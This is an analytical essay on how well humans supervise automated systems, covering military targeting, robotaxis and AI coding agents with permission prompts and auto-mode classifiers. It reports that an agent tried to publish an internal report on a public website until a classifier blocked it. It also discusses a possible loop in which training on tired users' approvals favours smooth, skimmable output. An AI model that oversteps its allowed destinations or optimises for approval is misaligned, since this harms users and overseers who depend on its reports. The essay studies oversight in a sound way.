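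The case for veto is much weaker for attacks on fixed targets. A warehouse will usually still be there in an hour, so an unanswered request for approval delays the strike but seldom prevents it. D is then the harm caused by the delay. Commanders who cite missile defence as a precedent for automatic strikes on buildings are relying on an argument that applies only when there is no time to wait for approval.

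### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise before some go unattended. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right again. (Olsen and Goodrich speak of interaction effort, because much of the work is thinking.)

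Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the formula by noting that while one robot runs unattended, the person can attend to others. If three interactions fit into the neglect time, the person can manage four robots, the original and three others.

If a robot can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the formula gives 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 robots. Helping five robots for 30 seconds each fills the whole 150-second cycle, leaving the supervisor no time for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell sharply once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that limit allows only three robots, since 70% of five is 3.5.

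Cummings and Mitchell also count the time a robot waits because the person is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They divide neglect time by interaction time plus waiting time, then add one. If each robot waits 30 seconds on average, the example becomes 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3 robots.

In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, failure to notice caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was with the veto display, so people lost track of drones even when the computer did the arming and firing. The experiment had few participants, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction, and Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

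A more recent paper, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), separates how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The wider the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability, the further the number of robots that person can handle falls below the maximum. In the example above, a nervous supervisor who returns to each robot after 60 seconds instead of 120 can manage three robots rather than five.

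Fan-out has a more basic weakness when the concern is missed context. It measures neglect by how well the robot performs its task, so a robot driving efficiently to the wrong house would score well for the whole trip. Olsen and Goodrich saw a mild form of this when users noticed that a robot was heading into a dead end before the robot detected any problem. A better neglect time for this purpose is how long the supervisor can safely go without checking whether the task still makes sense. For a patrol during ceasefire talks, that might be a few minutes, even if the robot could navigate alone all day.

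### A thousand targets in a day

The same arithmetic applies to people who approve decisions. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time, without sleep, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

No military would use one reviewer, and the time grows in proportion to the staff.

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | Time for each target | People needed for three eight-hour shifts |
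|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 30 |
| 21 | 30 minutes | 63 |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 150 |

These figures allow no breaks. If reviewers should be busy no more than 70% of the time, spending half an hour on each target requires about 30 people on duty and 90 in all. Giving each target two independent reviewers doubles both numbers. A large military could still staff this, so the pace alone doesn't prove that proper review was impossible. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's count of the software's users, but that count doesn't show how many of them check targets.

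Strikes planned earlier complicate the calculation further. A headquarters can review fixed sites long before a war, as Central Command did. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer had dealt with 800 of the thousand targets over the previous 30 working days. Working eight hours a day, that reviewer would have had 18 minutes for each. One reviewer on duty around the clock would then have about seven minutes for each of the 200 targets left for the day itself.

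Early review gives people time, but the record can go out of date before the strike, as it did at Minab. A short final check against newly collected information is therefore sensible.

The pace continued after the first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. One reviewer on duty at all times would have had a little over four minutes for each. As a campaign goes on, a target list drawn up beforehand is likely to explain less of its pace.

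Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI had helped compress processes that once took hours or days into seconds. A person's review doesn't speed up as much. If preparing a target used to take four hours and checking it took 30 minutes, the check was a small part of the total. Once preparation takes seconds, the check is nearly all of the delay, and a commander in a hurry will try to shorten it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

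### Twenty seconds

The best-known claim about review time concerns Lavender, an AI-based Israeli military system. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. He wrote that early in the war the army let officers adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why the system had marked someone or examining the raw intelligence. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) reports that one source described people as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male.

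The Israeli military disputes this. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It said its analysts must examine each target independently to verify that a strike is acceptable under international law and the military's own restrictions.

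RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test either account without access to the military's systems. The accounts conflict over what Lavender is, but less over the review, since an army can order independent examinations while some officers spend 20 seconds on them. Time-stamped records of what each officer opened before approving a strike would do much to settle how officers carried out the reviews.

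If *+972 Magazine* is right, officers were in the loop but their approval did very little. Keating cites its report that Lavender was wrong as much as 10% of the time. At 20 seconds per target, an officer can approve 180 an hour, and at that error rate about 18 of them would be people the system had wrongly marked. Checking that the target is male catches only the errors in which the system marked a woman. With p = 0.1, comparing the harms favours requiring approval if a wrong strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed one, which most people would surely accept. But requiring approval prevents few wrong strikes when the approver has neither the time nor the evidence to refuse.

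### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company, told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026, which his office published, that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. This is only a rough estimate, because some vehicles will be parked at any given moment and Waymo declined in the same letter to give its operator-to-vehicle ratio, calling it confidential business information.

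A ratio of 43 cars per agent is less alarming because the agents aren't watching the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an agent responds when a car asks for information, and the car can use or reject the advice. Waymo adds in its letter that exchanges typically last seconds and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each of an agent's 43 cars could request help about once every half hour. By Waymo's figures, 70 agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours of cover a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves under two minutes of agent time per ride. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time agents spend helping. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote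 Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

So the agents neither approve actions nor watch for ones to veto during ordinary driving. This works when the car detects a problem, such as a blocked lane, and requests help, but nothing triggers a request when the car misreads a scene with full confidence. The help may also be wrong. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although Waymo says its cars are designed to refuse unsafe suggestions.

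Other companies describe different arrangements in their replies to Markey. In a confusing pick-up area, a Motional car stops and proposes a plan, and an agent approves it or suggests another. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Military and office systems could also adjust staffing or workload in this way. If a targeting program slowed down when its reviewers fell behind, it would protect their time for each decision, which a fixed daily quota of targets would cut.

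### Sending only some decisions for approval

Many organisations can require approval for their most serious decisions and rely on a veto for the rest. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions. In 950 of them a wrong action causes a loss of 100D, and in the other 50 it causes a loss of 5,000D. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.8 as before, the supervisor's failures lead to a loss of about 200D if every action needs approval and 69D if every action runs unless vetoed. If only the 50 serious actions need approval and the rest run unless vetoed, the loss falls to 29D.

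Sorting also saves attention. At two minutes each, approving all 1,000 actions takes more than 33 hours, while approving 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes. The supervisor could instead spend ten minutes on each of the 50 serious cases and finish within a long working day, which ought to raise r where it matters most. The organisation still has to have someone watch the other 950 actions or acknowledge that they are unsupervised.

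The difficulty is deciding which cases are serious. A system that does not recognise why a Chinese ship matters will not send it for approval. Relying on the machine's own confidence has the same flaw, as does waiting for a robotaxi to request help. It is safer to require approval for every case with a plain feature that takes little judgement to identify, such as a foreign-flagged ship, a building near a school, a payment above a fixed sum, or an action that nobody can undo. These rules will send some harmless cases to the supervisor, which is acceptable as long as there are few enough to review.

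Fixed rules miss cases too, and people can get around them, for example by splitting a large payment into several small ones. A supervisor can look for such gaps by reviewing a random sample of the cases the rules let through. If 20 in a sample of 400 needed approval, the rules are probably missing about 5% of the routine pile. In the example, that is nearly 50 of the 950 routine actions, almost as many as the 50 the rules caught.

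A designer can also limit how long silence counts as permission. A patrol robot might act subject to veto for ten minutes and then stop until someone renews its authority. If the supervisor falls asleep, the robot can go on making mistakes for at most ten minutes. Having to renew the permission also gives the supervisor a regular occasion to check whether anything has changed. A missile defence can't safely stop in the middle of an attack, but most other systems can.

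## Keeping the supervisor alert and independent

A supervisor can have the right facts and enough time and still miss an error, because people who rely on a machine tend to watch it less closely and question it less. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, first with radar operators and most recently with people using chatbots. Most of their experiments involve technical errors, such as a faulty gauge reading, where something on the screen contradicts the machine. Errors of context are probably harder to notice, since the relevant fact may not appear on any screen.

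### How attention fails

People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in a 1948 study for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed signs of submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank clock face every second. They had to press a key when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 24 times an hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, and did slightly worse after that.

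Lapses in attention mainly affect people on the loop, who may sit for hours with nothing to do. If someone in the loop drifts off, the work soon stops. But an approver who reads hundreds of sound proposals is also looking for a rare event, and people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

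Complacency is a different problem, in which people stop checking a machine because it has been working well. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simulated flight. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught 82%. Other participants, who only had to monitor the gauges, caught nearly all the missed faults.

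So complacency is partly a sensible decision about where to direct attention. People with three tasks neglected the one that seemed not to need them. This affects an approver with a full inbox as well as a watcher with several screens, and it can greatly increase the expected loss. In the ship-boarding example, where a wrong action does 5,000 times as much harm as losing a right one, the expected loss under veto rises from 1D per action when the watcher is right 80% of the time to about 3.4D when the watcher is right 33% of the time.

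Even an attentive supervisor may lose situation awareness, meaning an understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of computer help. At one level the computer acted only with their consent, and at another it acted unless they vetoed it. When the computer then failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They still knew the basic facts but had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant. These problems were smaller at intermediate levels of automation.

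This favours approval over veto, provided the approver actually works through each decision.

### Losing practice

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rare, difficult ones. But people learn to handle difficult cases by doing the routine work that the machine has taken over. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* links this to what Endsley later called the automation conundrum, which is that the better the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over when they need to.

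In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's point to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, and the evidence for lost skill is still fairly thin. In one of the better studies, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for some patients. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before and 22% after. They may have lost some skill, but changes in the patients or the workload could also explain part of the fall.

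Students show a similar pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they retained. Calculators and spreadsheets had saved time without that loss, perhaps because they left the reasoning to the student.

Better automation can make a system safer overall even as its supervisor misses more errors of context. Suppose a system makes ten errors in every 1,000 actions, nine technical and one of context, and the supervisor catches 80% of each kind. On average, two errors get through. Engineers then eliminate the nine technical errors. With only one error left to catch in every 1,000 actions, the supervisor grows complacent and catches 33%. The number of errors that get through falls from 2 to 0.67, but missed errors of context more than triple, from 0.2 to 0.67, although the machine is no worse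 at context than before. An organisation that keeps a supervisor to notice context should therefore not assume that a more reliable machine makes the supervisor's job easier.

### Following the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it (a commission error), or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). Approvers are mostly exposed to commission errors because each case comes with a recommendation, while watchers are mostly exposed to omission errors because the absence of an alert suggests that nothing is wrong.

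In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. All of them had gauges they knew were always right. The aid made students worse at noticing events that it missed. They responded to these events 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without the aid. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

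Experience reduces a supervisor's tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestions but does not remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

Two experiments involved national security decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

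People in the middle of the scale for familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. These figures include switches to a correct answer, so the group most easily persuaded was not necessarily the most biased.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for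 cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

This result is encouraging for military training, but the experiment can't show that training caused it. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The test did not measure omission errors, which matter most for a watcher.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of rounds. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice and so would include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Still, distrust can do harm, and a supervisor who rejects everything is no more useful than one who accepts everything. Kahn and colleagues point to the Vincennes, whose crew overrode a computer that had correctly identified an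 airliner.

### Cognitive surrender

People may be more tempted to defer to a language model because it gives a fluent reason along with its answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered short reasoning puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

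In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Their confidence was also about 12 percentage points higher than that of people working alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think.

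The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half their answers wrong. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm, because the study randomized who had the chatbot and when it failed.

The other two experiments tested conditions that matter to a supervisor. In one, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, and among regular users of the chatbot, the share of correct answers on puzzles where it was faulty fell from 20% to 12%. In the last experiment, some people received a small payment for each correct answer and immediate feedback. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But their accuracy with a faulty chatbot was still only 46%, compared with 64% without a chatbot.

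These were puzzles with a single right answer and involved no supervision. An officer who knows that lives depend on an answer may try harder, but also has fewer ways to check it. The participants' confidence suggests that most of them didn't know when the AI was wrong. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes the finding as people relying on AI "even when they know it's wrong", which the experiments didn't show. The same article reports little sign that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' judgement.

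### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval for each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the army came to rely too heavily on automatic mode. Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

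The logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the army at first told crews not to use the mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step. The army trusted it greatly after the war, then cut crew training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, to no effect.

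On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had also failed, according to a statement to Parliament by the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004).

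*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry looked more closely at those procedures, and its summary, published by the UK Ministry of Defence, lists the crew's training and the system's criteria for recognising missiles among the contributory factors. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

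The summary also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, not that it was firing by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) connects this to the battery's communications equipment. The crew therefore had little outside information to check the computer against.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer directing several batteries ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

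The second look failed because it had turned an ordinary command to get ready into an approval to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unjust because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

An army general later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with a person at the controls. His view deserves weight because he gave his warning eleven years before the accidents, but he was also defending his own advice.

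### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path after each change. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

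The driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down at a phone, and looked up about a second before the crash. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. They named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

The investigators also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

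Uber had given one person a long, quiet task that Mackworth's results suggest people do badly, and relied on that person to step in when the software failed. The driver was still partly to blame for looking at a phone, and many other safety drivers did their job properly. But the driver also got no useful warning. An alert five seconds earlier that the software could not identify what it was detecting might have saved Herzberg's life.

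### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to protect a supervisor's independence is to have them commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI more often when they see its decision first, an effect called anchoring. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were just shown it with an explanation. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so an organisation should expect staff to look for ways around such designs.

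Deciding before seeing advice reduces deference to it but doesn't eliminate it. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first, and some people still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

The main drawback is the extra time. If forming a view from the evidence takes four minutes and checking a recommendation takes one, a reviewer's output falls from 60 cases an hour to 15 or fewer. That may be acceptable for the serious cases that an organisation sends for approval, but a four-minute review is too slow for a missile that arrives in a minute.

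### Showing doubt and sources

A machine that reports how sure it is should help people decide when to check it, but information about reliability seems much more useful to people who have learned what it means. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

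Citations can mislead too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link helps only if the supervisor opens it, so a form could require a detail found only in the original document. People also need to pass on the uncertainty behind their data each time they hand it over. Schneider, the former intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers fail to do this, which may have happened with the report on the Chinese ship.

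Confidence figures can also mislead a supervisor about context. A program's 98% confidence about a ship's cargo may be justified even if the program did not account for whether talks with the ship's government start the next day. A supervisor may read the 98% as confidence that boarding is wise. It is safer to state what the figure covers and list what the program did not take into account.

### Rotation and practice

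Good evidence supports rotation for simple watching. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. This doubles the number of people needed, unless they can do other useful work between watches. Every newcomer also starts without situation awareness. Overlapping shifts by five or ten minutes gives the newcomer time to learn what has changed, and nobody should hand over in the middle of an incident.

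Short watches keep people fresh, but they need long postings to become good at the job. Hawley complains that the army rotated Patriot operators into other jobs before they became proficient.

Practising failures addresses Bainbridge's problem by giving people experience of the difficult cases that automation has made rare. Before 2003, Patriot crews trained largely through rote drills that rewarded following the procedure. Afterwards the army added scenarios resembling the two accidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

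Training for errors of context needs variety more than repetition. One exercise might involve a ceasefire, another a building that has become a clinic, and a third no error, so that trainees don't learn to reject everything. Prompt feedback also matters. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they had both payment and immediate feedback, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. Real supervisors may wait months to learn that they approved a mistake, or never find out. An organisation can supply the missing feedback by planting known errors in the work, which also lets it measure how many the supervisor catches.

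### A second reviewer

Adding a second person can do little to prevent automation bias. In a follow-up experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the computer had not flagged (omission errors) and to follow its wrong advice (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

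A persuasive machine recommendation can mislead two reviewers in the same way, much as the shared records did in Belgrade. The second reviewer should therefore see the raw evidence without the recommendation, or use a source the first reviewer has not seen. Both should record their answers before either learns the other's.

A second approval can also take too long. After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule added a check by someone with a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives before permission could. Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never tested against one.

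## Supervising AI agents in software and office work

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send emails or buy train tickets. Most people who supervise agents at work are ordinary users trying to get something else done. In software, where agents are most common, users are moving from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in if needed, or to reviewing its work afterwards.

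### The options in one product

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers most of the possible arrangements for human supervision. Until August 2026, its default was the permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program stopped and waited for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could avoid the prompts by writing rules that allowed whole classes of commands, or by switching the prompts off. They could also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, but a sandbox has to be set up again for each new capability.

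New Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans now start in "auto mode", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A separate classifier program checks each action before it happens and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. The ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

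Users can also interrupt the agent while it works, approve a plan before it starts, or review the result.

| Arrangement | If the user does nothing | The user's role |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The agent waits | In the loop for that action |
| Approval of a plan | The agent doesn't start | In the loop for the plan, but not for each step |
| Automatic approval, user watching | The action goes ahead | On the loop, if the user can interrupt in time |
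| Automatic approval, user at lunch | The action goes ahead | Out of the loop |
| Review of code before release | The code stays unreleased | In the loop for the release |
| Review of messages already sent | Nothing changes | Out of the loop for those messages |

Interrupting an agent gives a user less control than it seems to. Many commands finish in under a second, so a user who sees an alarming one usually stops only the step after it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found five that users could not easily stop or steer during a task. Two of these were browser agents, which operate websites. Someone who asks such an agent to buy a flight may not notice that the date is wrong until the receipt arrives.

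### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds later. Anthropic interprets the rise as a change of strategy, from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to watching the agent and stepping in.

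That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting also pushed newcomers towards approval. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before publication averaged about five a day, so these users were unusually committed and presumably found that the agent worked for them.

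The figures also can't show how many errors people missed, because an error that nobody noticed leaves no interruption in the data. Nine interruptions in 100 turns would be an excellent rate if ten turns had gone wrong, but a poor one if forty had. Some interruptions also have other causes than a mistake someone noticed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they supply missing context or a correction in about three turns in 100. None of the most common reasons on Anthropic's list concerns a client, a law or a political fact, though that may only reflect what programmers work on.

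Software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic points out, because people can run code and compare versions before releasing it. A letter to a client can't be tested this way. Anthropic looked beyond programming in a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its business customers' agents. It found some sign of a human in the loop for 73% of the calls and judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit.

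Later, independent data suggest that most correction happens after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Correcting the agent afterwards is usually soon enough for code on a developer's own machine, but too late for a sent email or a completed purchase.

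Developers are also handing over more of the work. In over 50% of sessions in recent months, the agent wrote practically all the code that the developer kept, up from under 20% in February. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny would be worrying because an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in these sessions as in code that people wrote alone. The projects may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that careless review let the weaknesses through.

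### Approval fatigue

People who get many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan is a single decision about something the user cares about, while a prompt may concern one obscure command out of hundreds that day. People can also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so these rates may exaggerate how much more carefully they review plans.

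A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands, and a reviewer who caught only one dangerous command in seven would approve 99.9%, a difference few managers would notice. Cheng and Cheng (2026) suggest in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that repeated approval of similar actions may show that an organisation can safely automate them, but it may equally show that the approver has stopped checking them.

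Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

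The testers caught few of the commands that the software missed. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Using both checks together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% for auto mode alone to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, who might be more careful with a command that could delete a year of work. But the result is too lopsided for that extra care to make the permission prompt an effective check on dangerous commands. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rightly concludes that when an organisation treats approvals as a formality, its agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it.

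The experiment is much less informative about context. The danger was visible in the planted commands themselves, and no tester had to spot an action that was technically sound but socially or politically wrong. The classifier can catch some context errors if the relevant fact is recorded. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Anthropic has since given the classifier more such information, including whether a destination for code is public or private.

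### Whether agents wear out their supervisors

Anthropic responds to approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign the work around the person. Their August 2026 position paper argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight requires. They point out that an agent's user has to get a task done and supervise the agent at the same time. The user must check plans, commands, reasoning and exchanges between several models, all of which arrive faster than anyone can read them.

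Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approval could make agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which in turn make the next user less careful. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

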